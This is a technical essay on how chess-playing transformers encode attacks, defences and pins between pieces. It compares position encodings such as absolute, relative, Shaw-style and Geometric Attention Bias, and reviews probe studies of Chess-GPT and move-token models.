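# How chess transformers encode the relative placement of pieces

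## Chess relations and the models that might encode them

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and passes information between them in each layer. Language models are transformers, and researchers have trained other transformers to play chess, some from the written moves of past games and others from board positions. These networks can play well without searching through possible continuations. The largest such network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

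Good moves depend on which pieces can capture which, which ones protect each other and which cannot safely move, as well as on where the pieces stand. A network that plays well must be sensitive to such facts somehow, but its vectors need not encode them explicitly. The vectors could encode little more than the placement of the pieces, and the network could work out the rest piecemeal as it computes a move.

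### One position and its relations

Chess notation names a square by its column, or file (a to h), and its row, or rank (1 to 8), with a1 in the corner at White's left. In an example position with six pieces, White has a king on g2, a rook on e1 and a pawn on c4, and Black has a king on e8, a knight on e5 and a pawn on d6. The position's occupancy is that list, together with the fact that the other 58 squares are empty.

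Four relations follow from it:

- The rook attacks the knight, because e2, e3 and e4 are empty.
- The knight attacks the pawn on c4.
- The pawn on d6 defends the knight. If the rook takes the knight, the pawn takes the rook.
- The rook pins the knight against the king. The squares e6 and e7 are empty too, so if the knight left, the rook would attack the king.

All of these statements can be derived from the occupancy list, though it contains none of them. We can now add one pawn without moving the six pieces.

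| | Six pieces | White pawn added on e4 | Black pawn added on e7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks knight | yes | no | yes |
| Rook pins knight against king | yes | no | no |
| Pawn on d6 defends knight | yes | yes | yes |
| Knight attacks pawn on c4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Knight may capture on c4 | no | yes | yes |

The added piece also creates relations of its own (the rook defends a pawn placed on e4, for instance), but the changes among the existing pieces matter more here. The knight on e5 is now free to move, even though e5, e1 and e8 still hold the same pieces.

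### Exact definitions

The Laws of Chess of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, define a piece as attacking an enemy piece if the rules for how pieces move would let it capture on that square. Those rules do not include the ban on exposing one's own king, so the pinned knight on e5 still attacks c4, although it may not capture there. The last two rows of the table can therefore differ.

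Defence is the same relation as attack, but between pieces of the same colour. A piece defends another if it could recapture on that piece's square. A pinned defender often cannot legally recapture, so anyone who labels positions by computer has to decide whether its defence counts. It does if defence, like attack, is defined by how pieces move rather than by which moves are legal.

A piece's coverage is the set of squares it attacks or defends, given the pieces in its way. On an empty board, a rook covers 14 squares wherever it stands. In the six-piece position, the rook on e1 covers 11 because its coverage up the file stops at the knight. With a pawn on e4, it covers 10. The pawn is a blocker, a piece between a bishop, rook or queen and a square further along its line. Knights jump, so nothing blocks them. Pawns capture diagonally forward but move straight ahead, so a pawn covers the diagonal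 squares in front of it but not the square straight ahead.

A pin needs three pieces on one line: an enemy bishop, rook or queen that moves along that line, the pinned piece, and behind it a more valuable piece of the same colour. All squares between them must be empty. The pin is absolute when the piece at the back is the king, since FIDE forbids any move that exposes one's own king to attack. A rook pinned to its king along a file can move along that file. A knight pinned to its king has no legal moves, because every knight move leaves the line.

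In *Perception in Chess*, the psychologists Chase and Simon (1973) used a related list. They had three players copy positions from one board to another and recorded whether successive pieces were related by attack, defence, proximity, shared colour or shared type. Pairs that a player placed after a single glance at the original board had several of these relations at once more often than expected by chance.

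### What coordinates settle and what they leave open

Some relations between squares depend only on their coordinates. Let Δf be the difference in files between two squares and Δr the difference in ranks. The squares share a file if Δf = 0 and a diagonal if |Δf| = |Δr|, and they are a knight's move apart if one of |Δf| and |Δr| is 1 and the other is 2. Since the position of the pieces doesn't affect these relations, a program could compute them once for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares and then look them up.

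Attack and defence depend on what occupies the squares as well as where the squares are. A knight attacks an enemy piece that is a knight's move away, so this relation depends on the coordinates and contents of two squares. A rook's attack also depends on the contents of every square between the two pieces, up to six of them, and a pin depends on the contents of a longer stretch of the line.

This has a consequence for anyone who wants to read relations out of a network. Put a black knight on e5 and consider four positions, each with one white rook and one white pawn:

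- rook e1, pawn c5: the rook attacks the knight
- rook a5, pawn e3: the rook attacks the knight
- rook e1, pawn e3: the pawn blocks the rook
- rook a5, pawn c5: the pawn blocks the rook

Whether a white rook attacks e5 has a definite answer in every position, but a weighted sum of occupancy cannot give it. Such a sum assigns a fixed weight to each piece on each square, and the total is compared with a threshold. Between them, the two positions with an attack contain the same pieces on the same squares as the two without, so each pair's totals add up to the same number. No choice of weights can therefore put both attacks above the threshold and both blocked cases below it. Detecting the attack requires some computation between the occupancy and the weighted sum.

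### Several kinds of distance

"Distance" on a chessboard also has several meanings. The table gives the straight-line distance between the centres of two squares and the number of moves each piece needs to get from one to the other on an empty board.

| Squares | Straight line | King | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to h8 | 9.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| a1 to b1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible | 3 |
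| a1 to b2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a1 to b3 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | impossible | 1 |

The number of moves between two squares depends on the piece. On an empty board, a bishop can go from a1 to h8 in one move, but it can never reach the adjacent square b1, which is a different colour. A king's distance is the larger of the file difference |Δf| and the rank difference |Δr|, while a knight's distance has no equally simple formula near the corners.

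Blockers change these numbers too. In the six-piece position the rook reaches e5 in one move, but with a white pawn on e4 it needs three, by way of d1 and d5. If a researcher reports that a network gives "nearby" squares similar vectors, the first question is which of these distances the vectors follow.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's designers divide its input into tokens, which may be characters, moves or squares of the board. The model first represents each token as a vector called an embedding. A static embedding, such as the one for the letter N or the square e5, is the same in every chess position. A contextual embedding is the token's vector after some layers of processing, and it varies with the position.

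A static embedding of e5 could well reflect that e5 shares a file with e1, because that relation depends only on the squares' coordinates. Whether a knight on e5 is pinned also depends on where the other pieces stand, which changes during the game while the static embedding stays the same. Relations that depend on blockers can therefore appear only in contextual embeddings or in the information passed between tokens.

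At each token runs a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. In the usual design a layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads working side by side. From the current vector of each token i, a head computes three new vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and takes a weighted average of the values:

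outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and qᵢ · kⱼ / √d is the attention score for tokens i and j. A softmax turns the scores for each token i into weights that add up to 1. Position encodings, which represent each token's position, may change the vectors or add a term to the score.

Attention looks like a natural home for relations because it gives every pair of tokens a number. If the tokens are squares, a head could give a high score to pairs on the same file with a rook at one end and an enemy at the other. But the dot product draws on two vectors only. In the first layer the vectors for e1 and e5 contain nothing about e4, so their dot product is the same with or without the pawn there. It can take account of the blocker only in a later layer, after an earlier one has carried the contents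 of e4 into one of the two vectors. (A position encoding that draws on the whole board could get round this.)

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal vectors while the network stays unchanged. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) built such probes for Chess-GPT, a language model that learned chess from game records alone. Each probe multiplies a vector of 512 numbers by a 512 × 13 matrix and converts the result into probabilities for the 13 things a given square can hold: one of six types of white piece, one of six types of black piece, or nothing. Each square has a separate probe at each layer. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games absent from the model's training data and tested them on another 10,000 such games. A linear probe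 can compute little by itself, so its success suggests that the network already represents the fact in an easily readable form, provided the probe does worse on a control such as raw occupancy. To look for a relation, a researcher can replace the 13 categories with a label such as "a white rook attacks this square".

A probe may also pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the internal vectors. Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream without changing the written game, then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without that pawn. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used activation patching. They ran a network on two positions that differ in one detail, copied the vector at a single square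 and layer from one run into the other, and measured how much the network's move preference shifted. A large shift means the output depends on information in the copied vector. Interventions can also have unintended effects: when Karvonen erased the c2 pawn, the model's representation of the other pawns became less distinct.

### Three kinds of input

How much a network has to discover depends on what it receives, and chess transformers differ a great deal here.

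Chess-GPT receives the record of moves as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character and a vocabulary of 32 characters. Karvonen trained it from random weights on 16 million games from the website Lichess, only to predict the next character. The input includes neither the board nor the rules. Because "e5" is two tokens, no single token stands for the square, and any information the model computes about the whole board has to be stored in the vectors at the characters of the text.

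Other move-token models use a notation that gives each move by its start and end squares. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, made each square name one token, so that a game begins "e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3". They list what the model has to work out to continue: whose turn it is, where all the pieces stand, which of them can legally move, and where to. The notation also lets them test the model by supplying "f1", the square of a white bishop, after six half-moves and looking at the next token it predicts. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model has lost track of which piece stands on f1, since bishops don't move sideways, while predicting g2 would suggest that it has missed the white pawn there.

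The notation "g1f3" gives a move's origin square but not the type of piece, while "Nf3" gives the type but not the origin. In the second notation, identifying the piece that moved can therefore depend on a relation between pieces, such as a pin. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, both a knight's move from e2, and a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1. A knight move to e2 is written just "Ne2", because only the g1 knight can legally go there. A model that ignored the pin would have no basis for choosing which knight to move on its internal board.

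Square-token models receive the board position directly as input. Jenner and colleagues studied a network of this kind from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind a newer Leela network and Maia-3, which predicts the moves of human players. Each square starts with 12 yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of piece on each side, all zero if the square is empty. The model receives these entries for the current board and the seven before it, which makes 96 numbers per square, and the board is always oriented to the side to move. The Leela version adds 16 numbers, the same for every square, for information such as castling rights and repeated positions. Maia-3 adds 256 numbers that represent the two players' ratings.

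These models therefore don't have to reconstruct the board. But the starting vector for e5 holds nothing about the pieces on other squares, so the network still has to compute every attack, defence and pin. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Any information that affects the score for the knight on e5 taking on c4 must by then have reached one of those two vectors.

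The third kind of input, which Ruoss and colleagues used for their searchless model, is a text description of the board in a standard format called FEN. It lists the contents of the squares rank by rank, then gives the side to move, castling rights, a possible en passant capture (a special pawn capture) and two move counters. FEN abbreviates runs of empty squares, so the top rank of the six-piece position becomes "4k3". Ruoss and colleagues wrote these runs out in full so that every description has 77 tokens, 64 of them for squares. Occupancy is therefore available from the start, as it is in Leela, but the distance between two tokens is a poor guide to the distance between their squares. The tokens for h8 and a7 are adjacent even though the squares are on opposite edges of the board, and the tokens for the adjacent squares e4 and e5 are eight places apart. The network has to learn which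 tokens belong to the same file or diagonal.

The description leaves out the earlier moves, so the model cannot detect when a position has occurred three times, which allows a draw. In the main version, a surrounding program lists the legal moves and supplies them one at a time, and the network estimates the chance of winning after each. Unlike Chess-GPT, this network never has to produce a legal move by itself, so a pin matters only as far as it affects the chance of winning.

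## How the layout of the board enters the model

### Why attention needs a position encoding

The attention formula compares vectors and contains no reference to squares. If a square-token model received only the piece entries for each square, a1 and h8 would start with the same vector in the six-piece position, because both are empty. A head would multiply both vectors by the same matrices and get the same query, the same score with every token, and so the same weighted average. The small network that follows uses the same parameters for every token, so its outputs for a1 and h8 would also be equal. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the two vectors would stay identical throughout the model.

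Without a position encoding, the model also can't distinguish different arrangements of the occupied squares. Rearranging the input tokens rearranges the output vectors in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them, so the rook's vector would be the same whether the rook attacked the knight or stood in the opposite corner. There are about 54 billion ways to place six different pieces on 64 squares (including some that the rules forbid), and the model would treat them all as the same position. *Chessformer* predicts the result of the game from the average of the 64 final vectors, so its prediction would also be the same for all of these placements.

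A position encoding can remove this symmetry by changing the square vectors or the attention scores. Anyone who later examines the vectors needs to know which it changes, because a number added to an attention score is not itself added to any square's vector.

### A learned vector for each square

The simplest method adds a learned vector cᵢ to the token for square i before the first layer:

xᵢ → xᵢ + cᵢ

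This is the absolute encoding. Write q(x) and k(x) for the query and key that a head computes from a vector x. In the first layer, the dot product for squares i and j then splits into four parts:

q(xᵢ)·k(xⱼ) + q(xᵢ)·k(cⱼ) + q(cᵢ)·k(xⱼ) + q(cᵢ)·k(cⱼ)

The last part is a number for each pair of squares, which is the same whatever stands on them. Training can make it large for e1 and e5 and for other pairs on a shared file, but nothing in the design favours that outcome. The model has to learn from its training positions that e1 is related to e5 in a way that it isn't to f5. *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024) reports, as its title indicates, that what a model learns this way depends on the encoding's starting values.

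The searchless model of Ruoss and colleagues has an encoding of this kind, although Monroe and colleagues state that it uses rotary encodings on a board written out as a line. A rotary encoding turns each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's place in the sequence, so the attention score depends on how many places apart two tokens are and tends to weaken with distance. This would suit chess poorly. The squares a8 and h1 come first and last in FEN order, so attention between them would be weakest, even though a bishop can travel from one to the other in a single move.

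The description in *Chessformer* appears to be mistaken. Ruoss and colleagues write that they use learned positional encodings because their input always has the same length, and nothing in the searchless model's design weakens attention between opposite corners. The mix-up may have begun with the LLaMA language models, which use rotary encodings. Ruoss and colleagues adopt two features of LLaMA, the rescaling of vectors and the small per-token network, but don't list rotary encodings among them. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), which reuses their 77-token input, also cites them for a learned encoding.

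Designers can also put the board's geometry directly into the vectors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a Leela network that joins 64 extra numbers to each square's 112 input numbers. The extra numbers come from a 64 × 64 matrix that captures how piece moves connect the squares. If a probe decodes from this network's vector for e1 that a rook there could move to e5 on an empty board, it may only be recovering what the designers put in.

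Some Leela networks go further and give every square information about the whole position. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a blog post from the Leela project, describes an input stage that the team introduced with its BT3 network in 2023. For each square, the stage computes a different set of weighted sums over the occupancy of all 64 squares and joins them to the square's own input. The team added it because the first attention layer seemed to be doing little, and estimated that it improved the network as much as making the model 15% larger. BT3 and its successor BT4 are thus exceptions to the rule that a square's starting vector describes only that square. Weighted sums of occupancy can't detect a blocked attack, but the small nonlinear network that follows them could in principle detect some blocked attacks before the first attention layer.

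### A bias for each displacement

A relative encoding leaves the vectors alone and adds a learned number to the attention score:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + b(Δf, Δr)

The signed file and rank differences from square i to square j, Δf and Δr, each run from −7 to 7, so a head has 15 × 15 = 225 values, one for each displacement. It needs high values at 8 of these displacements to favour knight moves, and at 28 to favour the lines of a rook.

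The softmax exponentiates the score, so adding 2 to a pair's score multiplies its weight by e² ≈ 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The effects of the displacement and the contents of the squares therefore multiply. If the dot product is high for enemy pieces and the bias is high along ranks and files, the largest weights go to enemy pieces on the rook's rank and file.

The displacement from c1 to c5 is (0, 4), and 31 other ordered pairs of squares share it, including d1 to d5 and a4 to a8. What the model learns about one of these pairs immediately applies to the others. This helps with rooks, which move the same way everywhere except at the edges, but it is less suitable for pawns, because e2 to e4 and e4 to e6 have the same displacement and only a pawn on its starting square may advance two squares.

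The Leela team's first design avoided this by giving each head a separate learned number for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. The team reasoned that two squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart are closely connected in chess, however far apart they lie on the board. It estimated that these numbers made a network play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

### Vectors for each relation

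In both of these designs the added number ignores the pieces. The scheme of Shaw and colleagues, which researchers first developed for language, lets it depend on what stands on the two squares. Monroe (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, adopted it for an earlier architecture, also called ChessFormer. The relation between squares i and j gets three learned vectors, written here as rQ, rK and rV:

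scoreᵢⱼ = (qᵢ + rQᵢⱼ) · (kⱼ + rKᵢⱼ) / √d

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ + rVᵢⱼ)

Multiplying out the score gives the usual qᵢ·kⱼ and three new terms. The first, rQᵢⱼ·rKᵢⱼ, depends only on the two squares, as a plain bias does. The second, qᵢ·rKᵢⱼ, combines the relation between the squares with the contents of square i. With a rook on c1, this term can be large for squares on the c-file and the first rank, and with a bishop there, the same head can give more weight to the diagonals. The third, rQᵢⱼ·kⱼ, combines the relation with the contents of square j, which is useful for finding pieces that could move to square i.

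The change to the output affects the square vectors more directly. When information travels from c5 to c1, the head adds rV for that relation to what it passes on. The vector at c1 can therefore receive both "enemy knight" and "four squares up the file". With a plain bias, the relative position affects how much c1 receives from c5, but the head doesn't pass it on. Extra vectors for every pair of tokens would add a lot of overhead for a long text, but Monroe found the overhead negligible with only 64 tokens.

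### A bias computed from the whole board

Shaw's scheme still uses information from only two squares at a time, whereas Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), the encoding in *Chessformer*, uses information from all 64. Monroe and colleagues designed GAB because the importance of a geometric relation varies with the position. For example, a bishop's diagonals matter only while there is a bishop on the board, and distant squares have less to do with each other when fixed pawns block the lines between them.

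With the sizes used in the largest Maia-3 model, the calculation in one layer runs as follows:

1. Compress the board. A learned matrix reduces each of the 64 square vectors to 32 numbers. Placed end to end, they make a list of 2,048. A second matrix, followed by a nonlinear function and a rescaling step, turns the list into a summary of 128 numbers.
2. Produce mixing weights. A third matrix, again followed by a nonlinear function and rescaling, computes 128 weights w₁, …, w₁₂₈ from the summary for each attention head.
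3. Combine the templates. The model has 128 learned templates T₁, …, T₁₂₈, each a table with one number for every ordered pair of squares. All heads in all layers use the same templates, but each head mixes them with its own weights: Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ Tₖ,ᵢⱼ.
4. Add the result to the attention score: scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ.

The templates are fixed after training, but their weights depend on the board, so the 64 × 64 table B changes from position to position.

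On an empty board, 896 ordered pairs of squares are a rook's move apart. A head with 128 weights can't adjust the bias for each of these pairs independently, so B can't fully record which lines are open.

The smaller Maia-3 models and the 191-million-parameter Leela network also lose detail in the first step, because Monroe and colleagues replaced the first matrix and the list of 2,048 numbers with a plain average of the 64 square vectors. If each vector is only the sum of a part for the piece and a part for the square, the average reflects how many pieces of each kind are on the board but not where they stand. In later layers, the average can also reflect where they stand, because by then the vectors combine the two parts in more complex ways. In early tests with the small models, averaging lowered the accuracy of predicted human moves by only about 0.2 points, so the small models, at least,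 got most of the benefit without the longer list.

Lc0 has used this module since its BT2 network of March 2023, before it was called GAB. In February 2024, Lc0 described the same four steps under the name smolgen, with 32 numbers per square, a summary of 256 numbers, 256 weights per head and a final matrix shared by the whole model. The function that computes GAB in the *Chessformer* pseudocode is still called "sm_bias". An announcement of the *Chessformer* paper describes GAB as "previously referred to as Smolgen". Jung (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, a thread on a German computer-chess forum.

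### A rook on c1 and a knight on c5

The difference between the encodings shows up in a position with a white rook on c1, a black knight on c5 and nothing between them. The rook attacks the knight, but a white pawn on c3 would block the attack.

A displacement bias adds b(0, 4) to the score for c1 and c5 with or without the pawn, and a separate number for each pair of squares would also stay the same. Shaw's terms depend on the rook, the knight and the relation between their squares, so the pawn doesn't change them in the first layer either, unless the input stage has already mixed in information from the rest of the board.

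GAB can give the same pair of squares different biases in different positions. For example, a head might have two templates, with values invented here for illustration. The first holds +2 for every pair of squares on the same rank or file. The second holds −3 for pairs on the c-file with c3 between them, and 0 elsewhere. If the mixing weights are 1 and 0 when c3 is empty, the bias from c1 to c5 is +2. If a pawn on c3 changes the weights to 1 and 1, the bias falls to −1, and the pair's attention weight before rescaling becomes about 20 times smaller (e³ ≈ 20).

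Trained networks don't necessarily use GAB this way. Monroe and colleagues give an example of a head in a position with these two pieces, where Black's knight is pinned. The GAB part is high for squares a rook's move from c1, the dot product is high for important pieces, and their sum directs attention from c1 to the knight. But they found that GAB adapts mainly to general features, such as the stage of the game, and less to where individual pieces stand. The example shows that a head can combine how pieces move with what is on each square, but it doesn't show that the head's bias would fall if a pawn appeared on c3.

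A model without GAB can still take account of the pawn, but only after an earlier layer has copied information about c3 to c1 or c5. GAB achieves the same result in fewer steps.

### How much the encodings improve play

Monroe and colleagues trained small networks that differed mainly in their position encoding. They trained one set on games that Leela had played against itself, then had these networks play each other without search. In the table, move accuracy is how often a network's first choice matched the move played in the test games. Elo ratings are relative to the absolute encoding, which is set at 0.

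| Encoding | Parameters (millions) | Move accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 | 57.5 | 63.2 | +40 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 | 57.0 | 61.5 | −4 |
| GAB | 4.01 | 58.5 | 64.2 | +83 |

The margins of error are 0.1 points for move accuracy, 1 point for puzzles and 18 points for Elo. An 83-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 62% in games between the two networks. The larger GAB network has 9% more parameters than the networks with the other two encodings, but size explains only part of its lead. It is 1.5 points more accurate than the smaller GAB network, which has 2.51 million parameters to its 4.01 million. At that rate, 9% more parameters would add roughly 0.3 points, but GAB leads the relative encoding by 1.0. The smaller GAB network also matched the absolute encoding's playing strength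 with 68% of its parameters and 62% of its computation.

The second set of networks learned to predict the moves of human players on Lichess.

| Encoding | Parameters (millions) | Move accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 4.58 | 54.7 |
| Relative | 4.58 | 54.6 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.98 | 54.8 |
| GAB | 4.91 | 55.4 |

Here the relative encoding gave no gain. Human moves are partly unpredictable, especially those of weak players, which leaves less room for any encoding to help. Monroe and colleagues found that the encoding mattered more for predicting strong players' moves. But unpredictability can't fully explain the result, because GAB gained 0.7 points on the same data. The networks with a vector per square may already have learned as much about displacements as is useful for this task. The two sets of networks also differ in other ways. For instance, the human-move networks have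 larger per-token networks and use the averaged version of GAB. The margins in both tables account for the limited number of test positions or games but not for variation between repeated training runs, which matters for gaps as small as 0.1 points.

An older comparison gave similar results for playing strength. Monroe trained networks of about 6 million parameters on Leela's games and measured move accuracies of 57.44% with the absolute encoding, 58.23% with the relative one and 59.27% with Shaw's scheme. He noted that doubling a network of this size adds about 1.5 points, so switching from the absolute encoding to Shaw's scheme raised accuracy slightly more than doubling the network would.

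Neither comparison tests Shaw's scheme against GAB. Each scheme gained between 1.8 and 1.9 points over its own absolute baseline, but the two comparisons used different network sizes and training. Monroe may have preferred Shaw's at the time. He described the encoding in the network that generated his training games as slightly weaker than the one he had adopted, and that network appears to be one that *Chessformer* describes as using GAB. According to Lc0, BT2 was 110 Elo stronger than BT1 without search, but BT2 had more layers and heads as well as smolgen, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from smolgen.

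### Designed and learned geometry

Renumbering the squares at random before training, in the same way for every position, would show how much geometry an encoding has built in. A learned vector per square would work as well as before, because nothing in the 64 vectors initially marks e5 as lying above e4. So would a separate number for each pair of squares, and so would GAB, whose matrices and templates have no built-in order. A displacement bias would do worse, because it would force unrelated pairs of squares to share a number. The matrix of piece moves in some Leela inputs would be wrong for most pairs.

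The displacement bias and the matrix of piece moves therefore contain geometry by design, while the other encodings only give the network a place to learn it. Designers chose to make each token a square and to give GAB one number for every pair of squares. If a GAB template has high values along ranks and files, the network learned that pattern in training.

Where a model stores the board's geometry affects what a probe can find. With an absolute encoding, everything the model uses about the layout has to pass through the square vectors. With a displacement bias or GAB, the network can store in its bias tables the fact that c1 and c5 share a file, and use it in every layer without any square's vector containing it. A probe on the vector for c1 could then fail to find a relation that the network relies on. A head that uses the bias to bring information from c5 to c1 may also leave "attacks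 a knight" in the vector for c1, with no trace of the file or distance that connected the two squares.

For the same reason, an encoding's effect on playing strength is poor evidence about what the square vectors contain. GAB's 83 Elo gain could mean that the vectors contain more about attacks and pins, because heads find the relevant pieces sooner. It could equally mean that the vectors contain less geometry, because the bias now supplies it and leaves room for other information. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in their encoding and run the same probes on the vectors of each.

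## How models that read only moves rebuild the board

A model that reads only moves lacks the board encodings inside Leela and Maia-3. Its position encoding marks how far into the game record a token lies and gives no information about files or diagonals. The model must have learned any representation of the board's layout from sequences of moves.

### Prompting with a square

Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games written as start and end squares. They gave each model the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game (counting each player's moves separately), followed by the square of a piece other than a pawn. An answer was correct if the model's most probable next token was a legal destination for that piece. With 200,000 training games, the model answered correctly 97.7% of the time when the prompt ended with the square of the piece that the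 player moved next, and 91.9% when it ended with the square of another movable piece chosen at random.

In one variant of the training, a random 15% of moves began with a letter for the type of piece. Prompting the model with "N" then tested whether it would continue with the square of a knight that could move. It gave a correct square 100.0% of the time for the type of piece that moved next in the game and 99.6% for another type. It scored 97.0% and 93.1% on destinations, so it was better at locating pieces than at working out where they could go.

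The mistakes show a similar gap. The table shows how many illegal destinations the models trained without the extra letters gave in 1,000 prompts. The first number in each cell is for the piece that moved next, and the second is for another movable piece.

| Mistake | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| This type of piece never moves that way | 168 / 173 | 16 / 15 | 1 / 4 |
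| Another piece blocks the path | 48 / 90 | 30 / 54 | 10 / 26 |
| The move leaves the player's own king in check | 40 / 80 | 25 / 72 | 12 / 49 |

With more data, mistakes about the type of piece almost disappeared, while mistakes that involve several pieces fell more slowly. Rooks made 17 of the 26 blocked moves in the last column, and blocked moves tended to be longer than legal ones. King moves test coverage, because a king may not move onto a square that an enemy piece attacks. In 31 of 296 random prompts that named a king not in check, the model moved it onto an attacked square. When the king was in check and the prompt named another piece, 16 of 33 answers failed to deal with the check.

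Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may imitate typical moves from its training games without learning a general rule about blocked paths. A randomly chosen piece often has no sensible move, so the training games contain little to imitate.

We can learn little about pins from their results. In the 1,454 prompts where the king was not in check and another piece had to move, the paper counts no moves that illegally exposed the king, although it illustrates one such error. But every prompt named a piece with at least one legal move, so none asked the model to move a pinned knight.

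### A probe for every square

Karvonen trained two versions of Chess-GPT. The 8-layer version, with 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer version, with 50 million, did so 99.8% of the time. Copying whole games can't explain this, because every game in a random sample of 100 had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

The 13-way probes read the contents of 99.1% of squares correctly from the smaller model and 99.6% from the larger one. An earlier post, Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reported 99.2%. The same kind of probe scored about 75% on networks with random weights, probably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece.

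These easy squares could also inflate the score for the trained models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which mainly tests sparse autoencoders, therefore reports the probe's score without empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. The F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false reports, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. So the probe can find pieces that have moved, which it could not do by memorising the starting position.

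The board becomes readable gradually across the layers. The accuracy of reading it peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and didn't reach a similar level until layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen had expected a deep model to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### Mine and yours

The probes worked only when Karvonen accounted for whose turn it was. A single linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' turns, did poorly. Chess-GPT seems to represent a piece as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as white or black. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) had already reported the same encoding in a model trained on Othello, a game played with black and white discs.

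The choice of labels matters because a linear probe cannot work out a piece's colour from whether it is mine or yours and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be +1 if White is to move and −1 if Black is. The piece is white when m × s = +1, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and s, which cannot reproduce their product. Karvonen avoided this problem by training one set of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's, so that "mine" always means the same colour within each set.

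Karvonen guesses that the model learns one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both players. The model then wouldn't need to learn knight and rook moves separately for each side, since these pieces move the same way for both. Pawns complicate this because "my pawn" moves up the board for White and down for Black. Chessformer models avoid the problem by turning the board to face the player to move, but Chess-GPT reads game records in which each square has the same name whichever player is moving.

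Other chess models may store colour differently. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained probes with fixed white and black labels on a 12-layer model and reported high accuracy. They don't mention using separate probes for White's and Black's turns. If they didn't, colour was linearly readable in their model without relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours".

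### From squares to whole boards

Even with 99.2% accuracy per square, many of the rebuilt boards can contain a mistake. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting all 64 right would be 0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60, so about four boards in ten would have at least one error. At 99.6% per square, the chance would be 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77, and nearly one board in four would have an error.

An average accuracy of 99.2% per square means 64 × 0.008 ≈ 0.51 wrong squares per board. The share of boards with at least one mistake could be almost anywhere between 0.8%, if all the mistakes fell on boards that were wrong on all 64 squares, and 51%, if no board had more than one wrong square.

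In practice, errors cluster. When a model misses a move, it typically gets two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached. If all errors came in such pairs and the pairs were independent, about 77% of boards (0.992³²) would be perfect. Some games are also harder to follow than others. If half of all boards were perfect and the other half had an error rate of 1.6% per square, about 68% of all boards would be perfect, or (1 + 0.984⁶⁴)/2.

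Walker and Lyons (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Chess-World-Model*. They trained networks to output the full position after every move as 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights and move counters. For three of their tests on transformers, the table compares the measured share of positions with every label correct to the share expected if label errors were independent, which is the label accuracy raised to the power 75.

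| Transformer and test games | Labels correct (%) | Perfect positions if independent (%) | Perfect positions measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters, human games | 95.83 | 4 | 26.7 |
| 8 million parameters, human games | 99.45 | 66 | 74.4 |
| 37 million parameters, random games | 99.33 | 60 | 72.9 |

Assuming that errors on different squares are independent underestimates the share of fully correct boards every time. Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks learned from the correct boards, so their errors may follow a different pattern from those of Chess-GPT's probes. But if the errors clustered as much as in the last row, a probe with 99.2% accuracy per square would make at least one mistake on closer to 30% of boards than 40%.

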